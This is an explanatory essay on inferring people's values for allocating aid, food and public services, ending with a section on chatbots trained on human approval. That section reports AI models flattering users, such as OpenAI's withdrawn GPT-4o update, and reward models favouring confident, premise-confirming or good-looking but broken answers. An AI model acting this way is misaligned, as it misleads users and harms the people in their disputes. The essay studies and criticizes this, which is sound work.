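Björkegren and colleagues consider the residents' values broadly similar to those implied by the 1999 score, but residents would slightly favour indigenous families and penalize schooling far less. The 2003 score is closer to their answers in every row. If the programme had used the residents' weights, it would have ranked indigenous families much higher. Average consumption would have been only about 1.4 percent higher, and sick days and missed school days slightly lower. A comparison of average outcomes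 would therefore show little difference, even though the change would matter a great deal to the families who moved up or down the ranking.

*The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), an article for general readers by the same researchers, suggests that campaigners could audit a proposed policy without the government's permission and bring the results to a public hearing. But they would need good estimates of who gains, which usually require a randomized pilot.

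### A food charity's voting models

A designer can also learn people's values by asking them to make choices. 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, has volunteers drive donated food to organizations that serve people in need. Its staff decided where each load went, guided only by the charity's broad mission, and 20 percent of the organizations ended up with 70 percent of the donations. Nobody had planned this imbalance, which arose partly because staff tended to think of organizations they had recently sent food to.

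Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, invited the charity's donors, volunteers, recipient organizations and staff to build a system that would recommend where to send the food. In the first session, each participant made 40 to 50 choices between two invented recipients. Each description gave up to eight facts, including travel time, number of clients, local poverty rate and weeks since the last donation. It left out addresses and organization types, from which participants might have guessed the clients' race or age.

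From these choices, a computer estimated how much weight each participant gave to each fact, on the assumption that people usually, but not always, pick the recipient with the higher weighted sum. (Developers train language models on similar comparisons.) In the next session, participants wrote their own scoring rules, and many then answered more questions to retrain the learned model.

Fifteen people then compared their two models without knowing which was which. Ten thought the learned model represented their beliefs better, and five preferred their handwritten rule. For the 14 people who also completed a test of 50 new choices, the learned models predicted 83 percent of the answers on average and the handwritten rules 78 percent. One man from a recipient organization preferred his handwritten rule, although it predicted 76 percent of his answers and the learned model predicted 90 percent.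 He thought policy should come from principles and did not trust his own case-by-case choices.

The final system combined 23 learned or handwritten models. For each donation, every model ranks all the organizations that could take the food. Under the *Borda rule*, an organization gets more points the higher a model ranks it, and the one with the most points comes first. All but one of the participants thought some groups should have more influence than others. On average, they proposed giving staff 46 percent of the vote, recipient organizations 24 percent, volunteers 19 percent and donors 11 percent. Donors mostly agreed that they should have the least influence, since their part ends when the food leaves the building. A dispatcher sees the top twelve organizations and how each group's models ranked them, then makes the final decision.

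Lee and colleagues tested the system on records of 1,760 donations from 2018:

| | Staff's decisions | Combined models |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between organizations (Gini index, 0 to 100) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half that received least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate where the clients live | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The models would have spread the food more evenly and sent more of it to poorer areas, without longer drives. Because this was a simulation, it cannot show whether the organizations would have accepted the food. Nor can it show that participation produced the improvement, because the researchers did not include an algorithm designed without the participants. Random selection would have spread the donations more evenly still, with a Gini index of 32. Any program that chooses from all the eligible organizations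 each time avoids the staff's habit of returning to the same few, regardless of who sets its weights.

All the participants said that the charity's openness to different groups made the system seem fairer, and eight came to see the charity more favourably, some because they had found the decisions so hard to make themselves. Staff learned that the volunteers cared less about travel time than expected. But the study involved only a few people, who had given up several hours to take part, and it had no comparison group. The researchers had also not yet asked anyone how satisfied they were with actual deliveries.

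Seeing other people's values could also reduce trust. One volunteer discovered that staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, the factors that mattered most to her. She still called the algorithm fair because everyone had helped to make it, but she trusted the charity less.

Her concern looks justified given a later tool. Food Rescue Hero's *harnessing data for fairer food distribution* describes software that 412 Food Rescue now uses and that grew out of work with Lee and another researcher. The software removes organizations that are closed or cannot take the food, then moves others up the list if they are nearby or have not had a donation for a while. Staff had weighted these two factors most heavily. The tool omits local food insecurity because the data are patchy, and the description mentions no voting by donors, volunteers or recipients.

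The experiment gave participants an unusual amount of control while it lasted. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reviewed 80 research papers on "participatory AI" and found that most consulted people about particular settings instead of letting them make the main design decisions.

### A test on invented people

A researcher can check a model's predictions against people's later choices, but nobody has a record of people's true values to check the model's weights against. In *AllotNet*, Nowak (2026) gets around this by specifying the values of an imaginary population, generating 104 million answers from them, and testing whether the model can recover the values from the answers. The model is meant to learn how people in different cultures would share out humanitarian aid, so that software can put households in a queue for a human to review.

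It passed all 16 planned checks. It ranked seven moral criteria in the right order of importance and sorted the imaginary people into their hidden groups fairly well, scoring 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

Failing this test would have been a strong reason to reject the model, because a method that cannot recover values from millions of tidy answers is unlikely to recover them from a few thousand messy ones. Passing it is weaker evidence, since the simulated people answered according to rules that Nowak had written, while real people may not have stable weights on seven criteria. Nowak has not yet trained the model on real answers and expects the actual study to provide only several thousand comparisons for each part of the sample. Even if the model recovered people's values perfectly, that would not show that those values are good ones to follow.

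### Mistakes that look like values

Suppose the villagers chose D because they wrongly believed that she lives on $1.70 a day. They would then have preferred her to C even if they gave widowhood no weight. A calculation that used her true consumption would still yield a *w* of at least 0.154, and a government that adopted the result would give every widow in the country a bonus that no villager had intended.

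Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge the same problem when officials misjudge which families will benefit. They suggest showing the implied weights to officials, who can then correct the policy. Omitting a trait from the analysis can also make the estimates misleading. If a programme discriminates by race and the analyst leaves race out, the estimates may show a preference for the income typical of the favoured group.

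People can sometimes correct the mistakes themselves. One volunteer at the food charity found that he had sometimes favoured large organizations and sometimes small ones. When he had to write down a rule, he decided that size should not matter. For a staff member, the two methods gave different priorities that were harder to reconcile. Choosing between pairs made her think about daily operations, and the model learned from her choices emphasized travel time, but the rule she wrote emphasized poverty and income. She chose the learned model because it was more practical, though the rule appealed to her as an ideal. Neither was a mistake, so a designer who had used only one method would have recorded only part of what she thought.

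### Old answers and tactical ones

A learned weight stays the same until someone updates it, but people's views can change quickly. Many participants in *WeBuildAI* chose the learned model because they had trained it last, and it matched their views by then. Needs change too. In Indonesia, widowhood raised a household's odds of selection much less in the national programme of 2020 than in the first trial. The two programmes had different rules, so the drop may not mean that villagers changed their minds about widows. Still, a score fitted to the first trial would have put too much weight on widowhood in 2020, when villages were looking for people who had just lost their incomes.

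Retraining on recent decisions may not help if the system has influenced them. If dispatchers in a hurry usually accept the system's first suggestion, a model trained on their decisions would mostly relearn its old weights.

People may also change their answers once they know how a system will use them. Suppose five villagers rank C, D and E (the household on $2.60) for the last transfer. The Borda rule gives two points for first place and one for second. Three villagers rank them D, C, E and two rank them C, D, E, so D beats C by eight points to seven. If C's two supporters pretend that E needs the money more than D does, D drops to six points and C wins with seven.

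Lee and colleagues argue that such tactics would rarely be worthwhile in their system, because each person's model votes on many future donations that nobody can predict, but they had not tested this. However, a recipient organization knows its own size and its neighbourhood's poverty rate, so it could exaggerate the importance of whichever factor favours it. One organization would gain little this way, but several similar ones could shift the result.

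Households can also misreport their circumstances. Das mentions reports that people in Los Angeles lied to get a better score for homelessness services, and cites research on using later audits to encourage honesty. Officials who expect such lies may give less weight to traits that are easy to fake. An analyst who infers their values from the formula could then mistake this precaution for a judgment about who matters. Björkegren and colleagues think this problem was negligible in PROGRESA's first score, which the government had used only in a pilot.

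### Who disappears in the average

If nine in ten villagers ignore disability when they rank households, and the rest consider it as serious as losing half of one's consumption, then averaging their weights in logarithms makes disability equivalent to a cut in consumption of only about 7 percent. The few who weigh it heavily may be the ones who have lived with a disabled relative and know the hardship it causes.

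Averaging can also produce a rule that few people support. At the food charity, some participants wanted to favour large organizations and others small ones. Averaging their weights could cancel out these preferences and make size appear not to matter. Nowak cites a proof that a model fitted to the pooled choices of people with different, unrecorded circumstances in effect combines their values by the Borda rule, and that the winning option may harm a minority.

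Designers can at least keep the disagreement visible. Nowak's model has eight separate sets of values and blends them based on information about each person. The food charity's dispatchers could see how each group had ranked an organization. But each load of food can go to only one place, so someone still has to decide how much each group's opinion counts.

A system also cannot learn from people who were never asked, and none of the food charity's 23 models was based on the judgments of the people who eat the food. Recipient organizations often had no reliable way to contact their clients, some of whom lacked regular access to email or a phone. Lee and colleagues planned to include clients in a later version. Until then, only the recipient organizations spoke for them, and those organizations were also competing with one another for donations.

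## What to do when measured welfare and local judgment conflict

Even if a government knows exactly how much weight villagers give to widowhood, it must still decide whether to follow their judgment when that means leaving out a poorer couple. If officials overrule the villagers, they may lose the cooperation of the people who must carry out the decision.

### What it costs to overrule people

Anger over the recipient lists for Indonesia's national cash programme led some village leaders to resign and more than 2,000 officials to refuse to take part, according to 2008 newspaper reports that Alatas and colleagues cite. The refusals should be weighed against the size of the programme, which paid about $10 a month to 19.2 million households.

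The later village-fund programme covered 64,886 villages by 2021, according to Sumarto and colleagues. If there were about as many villages in 2008, and each official who refused came from a different one, the refusals affected about 3 percent of villages. Blocking roughly that share of payments would cancel the formula's advantage in the first trial. But the actual loss was probably smaller, because several officials may have worked in the same village and some of the money may have reached households without their help.

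Enumerators first asked neighbourhood leaders which households might qualify, then applied the formula to those households. The statistics office made the final selection, but local leaders had helped draw up the lists that angered people, so the refusals are also not simply evidence against formulas.

Bad lists may do wider damage. *Can Mistargeting Destroy Social Capital and Stimulate Crime* (Cameron and Shah, 2014) links mistargeting (money going to the wrong households) in an Indonesian cash programme to more crime and less participation in community life. The mistargeting was not assigned at random, so this evidence is weaker than a trial's. A badly run local administration might produce both a bad list and more crime, and a community whose members already distrusted one another might find it harder to draw up a good list.

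The finding also concerns errors in the lists of recipients, not the overruling of villagers. A village that pays D instead of C should have more trouble than one that follows the formula if people resent payments to households that consume too much, and less if they resent payments that go against their own idea of who is poor. The higher satisfaction in the Indonesian community villages suggests that the second kind of resentment was stronger there, but the trial did not measure crime.

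According to Devpolicy's *Who gets help and why* (2026), Indonesian officials began checking 12 million social assistance recipients after media reported in September 2025 that 45 percent of recipients might be the wrong people. The removal of 1.9 million set off protests and complaints, especially from those who blamed a system error or a false accusation. People who lose a benefit have a reason to protest whether or not the decision was correct, so the protests do not show how many removals were mistakes.

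### Seven rules for one village

In the imaginary village of six households, the metric favours C, the couple who consume $1.80 each, and the villagers favour D, the widow who consumes $2.10. Suppose the villagers' full ranking, from poorest to richest, is A, B, D, C, E, F. The government could settle the matter in several ways:

| Rule | Who gets the money |
|---|---|
| The metric decides | A, B, C |
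| The village decides | A, B, D |
| A weighted sum of the two decides | A, B and either C or D, depending on the weights |
| The village decides above a welfare floor | A, B, D if the floor is $1.70; A, B, C if it is $1.90 |
| The village may add names but not remove them | A, B, C, D, if there is money for a fourth transfer |
| The metric decides, but households may appeal | A, B, C, unless widowhood is a ground for appeal |
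| A lottery decides close cases | A, B and either C or D, by chance |

*A weighted sum* sounds like a compromise, but it may not be one. Suppose the government adds up each household's places in the two rankings, giving consumption a weight of λ and the villagers a weight of 1 − λ. C is third by consumption and fourth for the villagers, and D is the reverse:

C: 3λ + 4(1 − λ) = 4 − λ

D: 4λ + 3(1 − λ) = 3 + λ

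The last transfer goes to the household with the lower total, which is C if λ is above one half and D if it is below. The result in this case therefore depends only on which household is favored by the ranking with more weight.

The rule becomes more useful if the government replaces the consumption ranking with consumption itself, because the villagers can then override a small difference but not a large one. Let the score be

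log(consumption) + *k* × (place in the villagers' ranking)

and let the lowest scores get the money. D is one place ahead of C, so she wins if *k* is at least log(2.10/1.80), or about 0.15. If the villagers had instead put F, the household on $4.00, one place ahead of C, F would win only if *k* were at least 0.80. A government that set *k* at 0.3 would accept the widow and refuse the rich household.

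But villagers who know the rule can exaggerate. With *k* at 0.1, their honest ranking would not get D the money. If they moved C from fourth place to last, D would be three places ahead instead of one, and she would win.

*A welfare floor* guarantees a transfer to every household below some level of consumption and lets the villagers distribute the rest. A floor of $1.70 protects A and B, and the villagers give the last transfer to D. A floor of $1.90 also protects C, which leaves no transfers for the villagers to distribute. The floor has to be low enough for the budget to cover everyone below it.

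Officials also have to know who is below the floor, and in practice they would have only the formula's predictions. In the first Indonesian trial, the formula missed many of the very poorest, and villagers working without a floor reached them at least as well as the formula did.

The government could instead apply a floor to the list as a whole, accepting the villagers' list if it did at least 90 percent as much good as the metric's. Suppose each transfer raises each household member's consumption by 20 cents a day, and all households count equally. The villagers' list does only 67 percent as much good when measured by the poverty gap, because D is already above the line. With the σ of 3 that Aiken and colleagues used in Bangladesh, it does 94 percent as much and passes. An official could therefore settle the dispute between C and D by choosing the welfare measure, without mentioning either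 household.

### Adding names without removing any

If there is money for a fourth transfer, the village can help D without taking anything from C. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* supports expanding a programme that serves too few people. It adds that officials with a fixed budget should shift money between extra places and better selection until the last dollar spent on each does the same amount of good.

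Indonesia's national programme of 2020 offers some evidence that villages would use extra places about as carefully as existing ones. The government divided most of the village grants equally regardless of population, so small villages could pay a larger share of their households. Sumarto and colleagues found that selection depended on consumption about as strongly in villages with more places per household as in villages with fewer.

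Without extra money, the government can reserve some places. It did this in the 100 villages of the Family Hope Programme experiment where residents could add names but not remove any. Households on the government's list from a 2008 census kept their places if they still lived there and met the programme's family conditions. In the imaginary village, the government would guarantee places to A and B and let the villagers give the third to D.

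Sumarto and colleagues report broadly similar results whether residents could only add names or could also remove them, except that consumption influenced selection less when they could only add. They attribute this to residents' narrower choice. The result weakens the case for protecting the poor from their neighbours by guaranteeing that names already listed stay on the list, because lists followed consumption more closely without that guarantee. The guaranteed names came from a census about three years old, so residents who could only add names had to keep any family that had since become better off.

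The effect on satisfaction is less clear. The main comparison in the 2014 report by Alatas and colleagues combines the two kinds of community village, so the higher satisfaction in those villages does not show whether people minded being unable to remove a name.

### Appeals and applications

An appeal can correct a result that is wrong by the formula's own standard, as it was for the farmer in Murang'a County, Kenya. If error is the only ground for appeal, D has no case, because the formula measured her consumption correctly. If a panel may also consider widowhood, the villagers and the government would argue about who sits on the panel and which reasons it should accept, instead of arguing about the list.

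In another 200 villages in the Family Hope Programme experiment, anyone who wanted the benefit could go to a registration site and answer the formula's questions. About 19 percent of households did so. Officials then visited most of the households that seemed poor enough to qualify, checked their answers, and removed about half of those they visited from the list. A programme that accepted every appeal on the applicant's word would probably pay many people who do not qualify.

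In villages that used the application process, the final recipients consumed about 12 percent less than those in villages where officials had applied the formula to a list drawn up in advance. The application process therefore selected recipients better by the government's metric, though the difference was significant only at the 10 percent level. Yet residents thought it was less accurate, and their satisfaction was 0.05 lower on a scale from 0 to 1.

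Alatas and colleagues suggest that people may have criticized the application process more because they knew more about it. About 59 percent of respondents in the application villages could say how satisfied they were, compared with 30 percent in the formula villages. An appeals process might also lead to more criticism, because residents would learn of mistakes they would otherwise never have heard about.

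### Drawing lots

A lottery makes most sense when the metric cannot reliably show which of two households is poorer. Suppose the formula's predictions are typically off by about 30 percent (a standard deviation of 0.3 in log consumption), and that its errors for C and D are independent. It would then rank D as poorer more than a third of the time, although C consumes less. An official who always pays the household with the lower score is therefore already choosing partly by chance, without disclosing it.

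A public draw would give C and D an equal chance and spare their neighbours from ranking them. The loser might also accept a draw more easily than a verdict that the other household needs or deserves the money more. But villagers who believe they owe D the money would not consider the two claims nearly equal.

The government would also have to decide how close to the last place a household must be to be included. If it included every household within a dollar of the last place, E would have as good a chance as C, despite consuming 80 cents a day more.

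### When the village shortlists and the formula chooses

In the hybrid arm of the first Indonesian trial, the villagers' ranking produced only a shortlist, and officials used the formula to make the final choice. In the imaginary village, the villagers would shortlist A, B, C and D, and officials would select A, B and C. The villagers would take part in every decision except the one where their judgment differed from the formula's result.

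If the two stages were reversed, officials could use the formula to shortlist the same four households, and the villagers would then pick A, B and D instead. The group that draws up the shortlist can only rule households out, so the group that chooses last decides the close cases.

Villagers could also save D by shortlisting A, B, D and E, so that C never reached the officials. This would have been hard to plan in the trial because residents did not know how many households would get the money.

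Alatas and colleagues compared the hybrid and community villages with those that used only the formula:

| Change compared with the formula alone | Community | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Households misclassified by consumption | +3.1 points | +2.9 points |
| Rank correlation with consumption | −0.065 | −0.067 |
| Rank correlation with neighbours' private rankings | +0.246 | +0.143 |
| Household satisfaction, from 1 to 4 | +0.25 | +0.06 |
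| Complaints to the subvillage head | −2.7 | −2.0 |
| Heads who thought the method appropriate | +38 points | +19 points |

All these differences are statistically significant except the hybrid's effect on household satisfaction. The differences in the first row are significant only at the 10 percent level.

The officials' check made the lists match the neighbours' opinions less closely, without making them match consumption any better. One reason may be that a poor household had to pass two stages. Officials could not add back a family that the villagers had left off the shortlist, and the formula then introduced further errors. If each stage independently kept 80 percent of the poor households, only 64 percent would remain after both.

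Village heads were happier with the hybrid than with the formula alone, and they heard fewer complaints. In a simulation of a $10 monthly transfer, the hybrid also reduced the poverty gap very slightly more than either of the other methods, though the differences could easily be due to chance.

### Limiting the harm to any one person

None of these rules accounts for how strongly people feel. Most of a village might slightly prefer D while a few residents strongly prefer C. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, propose that an AI system maximize total welfare subject to a limit on how much any person or group can lose.

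They describe the preferences of person *n* as a list of weights, *θ*ₙ, one for each feature of the options, such as a patient's years on a waiting list. They then summarize all of a system's choices as a second list, *ψ*, which they call its *impact*. It records how far, on average, the system's choices lean towards options with more of each feature. Multiplying the two lists feature by feature and adding up the results gives the person's welfare:

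*U*ₙ = *θ*ₙ · *ψ*

A *U*ₙ of zero means that the system does no better or worse for that person than a coin toss. A computer looks for the impact that maximizes the weighted total of everyone's welfare while keeping each *U*ₙ at or above a chosen minimum, *b*ₙ. Because welfare is a simple sum, this is a linear optimization problem, which can be solved reliably. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the answer is the same as if the computer had ignored the minimums and given extra weight to the people who would otherwise have fallen below them. A designer can also protect a group by setting a minimum for its members' combined preferences.

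Suppose five residents judge a long series of cases like C and D. Four of them prefer the widow each time with a strength of 1, and the fifth prefers the couple with a strength of 3. If the system picks the widow with probability *p*, each of the four has a welfare of *p* − ½ and the fifth has −3(*p* − ½). The total is *p* − ½, so without limits the system would always pick the widow, leaving the fifth resident with a welfare of −1.5.

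If nobody may fall below −0.6, *p* can be at most 0.7, so the system would pick the widow in 70 percent of cases and the couple in the other 30 percent. With a limit of zero, it would toss a coin in every case. In this simple example, the limit on harm amounts to a lottery whose odds depend on how strongly people feel. Where cases differ in several ways, the system can instead let the fifth resident have her way in the ones that matter most to her.

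The residents in this example also have a reason to exaggerate. If the fifth resident claimed a strength of 6, she would outweigh the other four, and the system would always pick the couple. A *random dictatorship* removes this temptation because it picks one person at random for each case and follows that person's choice. Strength of feeling then makes no difference, and the widow would win 80 percent of the time.

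### Kidneys and donated food

A random dictatorship can be wasteful because it sometimes follows a person whom almost everyone else disagrees with. To estimate the loss, Wojtowicz and colleagues used real people's choices. In one dataset, respondents chose between pairs of kidney patients who differed in five ways, including how long they had waited and how many years of life they would gain. Another dataset came from 19 participants in the *WeBuildAI* study of food donations.

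In both the kidney and food sets, participants mostly agreed on whether a factor should count for or against a recipient, but disagreed about how much. A random dictatorship, which gives everyone an equal chance of being the one who decides, would lose 15.7 percent of the highest possible total welfare for kidneys and 31.0 percent for food. It would lose 41.8 percent on trolley problems, where people choose which of two groups should survive an accident.

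The loss for food is surprisingly large given how much people agreed on, but two people who both favour short drives and poor neighbourhoods can still make opposite choices when the poor neighbourhood is farther away. Some of the measured disagreement may also be noise, since the kidney respondents changed their answer 6.9 percent of the time when they saw the same question again.

Wojtowicz and colleagues illustrate the limits on harm with a different dataset, in which 2,387 people compared chatbot answers. Without limits, the system left some people worse off than a coin toss would have. The limits kept everyone at or above the chosen level but lowered average welfare, and stricter limits lowered it more. Most of this drop came from a small number of people whose preferences were hard to reconcile with everyone else's. The limits would probably lower average welfare less for kidneys and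 food, because people there disagree less about which way each factor should count.

In these calculations, the system "harms" the people who answered the questions when it makes choices they dislike, and the limits protect only those people. A patient who does not get a kidney is not counted unless that patient was also a respondent. In the village, the limit would protect a resident who sides with C, but it might do little for C. To protect the households themselves, a designer would have to include what each household gains or loses from the money, and would again have to decide how to measure it.

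Someone also has to set the limits, and Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that this gives that person or body power. They treat the choice of who sets them as a governance question that their method does not resolve.

### School start times in Boston

In 2017 Boston's public schools used an algorithm from MIT researchers to plan new start times. A bus can serve several schools in one morning if they start at different times, so start times affect transport costs. The district wanted to spend less on buses, start teenagers later because early mornings cut into their sleep, and get young children home before late afternoon.

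When the district announced the timetable that December, many parents were furious. Some elementary schools would have started at about 7:15 a.m. and finished in the early afternoon. Parents said they could not arrange their jobs and childcare around those hours. The district withdrew the plan before the end of the month.

The parents could accept that teenagers need more sleep and still object to the timetable, because it improved the district's overall figures by imposing large changes on particular families. A limit on how early an elementary school could start would have protected the families with the worst hours, but it would have required more buses or fewer late starts for teenagers. Withdrawing the plan left in place the early starts that the district had been trying to end.

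### Welfare checks in Amsterdam

Amsterdam's Smart Check was a model for choosing which welfare applications city staff should investigate. The city trained it to predict which ones were likely to contain errors or fraud. Officials hoped it would find these cases more efficiently and with less bias than caseworkers did, so that staff could leave other applicants alone.

The city's Participation Council, which represents people who receive benefits, opposed the model. Its members worried about discrimination and objected to a system that treated people who needed help as potential cheats.

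The city tried to address the first concern. Its tests showed that an early version of the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants who were not Dutch, so developers adjusted the training data. But when staff tried the model on real applications in 2023, it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women. It also did not outperform the caseworkers, and the city abandoned it.

Better data might have fixed the bias, but it would not have answered the objection to scoring applicants for suspicion at all. The seven rules for the village would not have helped either, because they assume that everyone accepts the list's purpose and disagrees only about who should be on it. The city dropped Smart Check after it performed badly. If the model had worked, officials would have had to decide whether the recipients' objection alone was reason enough to drop it.

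## When approval itself is the metric: AI models trained on human ratings

In the Indonesian villages, statisticians fitted the formula to consumption, and researchers then asked residents what they thought of the list. Nobody had adjusted the formula to please the residents, so their answers could reveal a fault that didn't show up in the accuracy score. Companies that build chatbots, by contrast, train their models partly on people's approval and seldom measure whether users end up better off.

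### From ratings to a reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. Engineers start with a base model that has learned to predict text, and train it to imitate good answers from people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a program scores them, and the engineers adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

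The score combines several reward signals. A common one comes from a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. To build it, a company shows people pairs of answers and records their choices. A computer then fits scores to those choices, usually with the same model that Wiegand fitted to village rankings. For two answers, it reduces to

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / [1 + exp(score of B − score of A)]

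Once the reward model exists, it can score any number of answers that nobody has read, so the chatbot learns from predicted approval.

People approve of things for many reasons. Edelman and colleagues point out that a choice can reflect an impulse, an addiction or social pressure as easily as a value, and that preference data do not show which.

*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what two of OpenAI's reward models had learned. One learned from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, and the other from experts who knew OpenAI's policies. The researchers trained a language model to write scoring guides in plain English. A separate model used each guide to judge pairs of answers, and a guide scored higher the more closely those judgments matched the reward model's preferences.

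The guide for ordinary users favoured answers that accepted the user's premise and confirmed it in a confident tone. It rewarded concrete products such as lists and code, even with minor inaccuracies, and penalized caution. The experts' guide put more weight on accuracy and penalized invented details. However, the two groups had seen different questions and answers, so differences between the groups do not fully explain the contrast. The guides are also only approximations, and those for ordinary users matched the reward model's preferences on about 76 percent of new pairs.

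In another test, on web design, a reward model preferred the better-looking of two pages even though some of that page's buttons did not work. The people who trained the model had compared the pages' appearance.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI says it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

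Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.3 on thumbs, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If thumbs have a weight of *w* and the main signal has the rest, the candid answer wins when

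0.9(1 − *w*) + 0.3*w* > 0.5(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w*

which means that *w* must be below 0.4. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.3 would leave the candid answer ahead, and a further small increase would put the flattering one ahead.

Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. Those who tried the update seemed to like it. But the test had the same weakness as judging a consumption formula by how accurately it predicts consumption. If users reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it in the test too.

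Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but none had explicitly reported flattery, and the company had no specific test for it before launch. OpenAI released the update because users' responses were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. The episode does not show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and its explanation is an early assessment of its own mistake.

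OpenAI then promised to test for flattery before each launch and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when users' responses look good. It also planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice people come to regret, but long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, and someone could remain pleased for years with advice that lost them a friend.

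OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) cites the company's public commitment to optimize answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time in the app that does users no good. To know whether it is keeping that commitment, OpenAI would need some measure of benefit besides approval.

### Flattering advice about quarrels

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured both what people thought of flattering advice and how it affected them, across two experiments with 1,604 people in the United States. A longer version published in *Science* in March 2026 (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third experiment and brought the total to 2,405 people.

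The researchers first measured how often 11 AI models sided with users. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had judged every one of these writers to be in the wrong. On average, the models took the writer's side 51 percent of the time. In one exchange described by The Decoder, someone asked about hanging rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate. Companies have since replaced many of the models in the study, so the rate may have changed.

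In two of the experiments, participants imagined that they were the person at fault in one of four such disputes. They read an answer that either approved or disapproved of what they had done, and then wrote a message to the other person. The researchers also varied the answer's tone in one experiment and its stated source, a person or an AI, in the other. In the remaining experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 800 people to a chatbot that approved or one that did not, and each person discussed a real conflict of their own with it for eight turns. The approving chatbot took users' side about as often as leading commercial models did.

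These are the estimated effects of approval, on scales from 1 to 7:

| | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, stated source varied | Own dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
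| Willingness to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All the effects are statistically significant. A company that compared the two kinds of adviser on quality, trust and return visits would have chosen the flattering one in every experiment. The messages to the other person showed the same pattern as the ratings of willingness to make amends, with about 75 percent of people apologizing or admitting fault after a disapproving answer, compared with 50 percent after an approving one.

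Warning people would probably not help much. Participants rated answers lower when they thought an AI had written them, but those answers influenced them just as much. A neutral, machine-like tone made no difference to their judgments either. Many described the flattering models as "objective" or "fair".

The experiments leave some doubt about how much harm flattery does. They had no neutral adviser, because readers often took neutral answers as approval. The results therefore cannot separate the effect of approval from the effect of disapproval, or show whether people would have liked a tactful answer in between. The researchers measured what people intended to do, not whether they later made up with anyone. In the live chats, nobody had established who was to blame, so some participants may have been right not to apologize.

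The evidence that approval is an unreliable check on advice is therefore stronger than the evidence about the size of the damage. In the imagined disputes, where outsiders had blamed the person, participants still rated answers that took that person's side higher.

In the first Indonesian trial, a government could count residents' satisfaction as a benefit and weigh it against a small loss of welfare. Satisfaction from flattery is harder to count this way. If a chatbot pleases a man by falsely telling him he did nothing wrong, his pleasure comes from the mistake, and most people would not want to be pleased that way. The ratings also leave out the friend who is waiting for his apology.

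### Training on results instead

A company could reward advice for its results. Kazeev and Phan, who want AI systems to meet minimum standards of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, propose judging personal advice by whether the relationship recovers and medical advice by the patient's health. They warn that a system that learned only from results would learn to exaggerate, because patients may take a medicine more regularly if they overestimate how well it works. They therefore require honesty even when dishonesty would produce better results.

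An honest system could still pursue the wrong result. If the metric is whether couples stay together, a chatbot will score well by encouraging everyone to apologize, including a woman whose husband mistreats her.

### What the villagers had and raters lack

Approval was a better guide in the Indonesian trial partly because the villagers ranked people they knew, could not place everyone at the poor end, had to speak in front of one another, and went on living with the families they had ranked. Chatbot raters usually work under none of these conditions, though companies could reproduce some of them.

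*Knowing the people* is difficult to reproduce. A paid rater reads a stranger's question and can't find out what the stranger left out. Users who rate their own conversations know their own lives better than any neighbour does, but they have heard only their own side of a quarrel. In a study with volunteers, researchers could ask the other person, or a friend of both, to rate the advice, but a company could hardly do this for millions of private conversations.

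It could at least avoid relying on the person who receives the praise. The Reddit readers were strangers to the writers and had no reason to spare their feelings. But strangers may lack expertise, and Kazeev and Phan argue that people without it often judge an answer by its fluency, confidence and length.

The *fixed budget* is the hardest condition to reproduce. When villagers ranked one household as poorer, they had to rank another as better off, and they knew that money was at stake. A user can give every answer a thumbs-up. Raters who compare two answers do have to reject one, but no family loses anything as a result. A company could limit each rater to ten approvals per hundred answers, which might make them more selective, but still no one would have a reason to object, since flattering one user takes nothing away from another. Only a system that distributes something scarce, such as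 the donated food in Pittsburgh, has that condition built in.

Companies could more easily reproduce *the argument*. Small groups of raters could discuss a pair of answers before choosing between them, giving reasons that the others might challenge. This would cost much more than collecting clicks, so a company might keep it for questions on which individual raters disagree. Raters might also go along with whoever spoke first.

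Users live with the result of the advice they follow, but they usually rate it before they know how things turned out, and paid raters never find out. A company could ask users a month later whether they had apologized, what happened and whether they would still recommend the advice. Few would reply, and those who had lost a friend might not answer or might blame the friend. The replies would still give some information about what happened after the advice, which a rating given the same day cannot.

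### Asking the public about the rules

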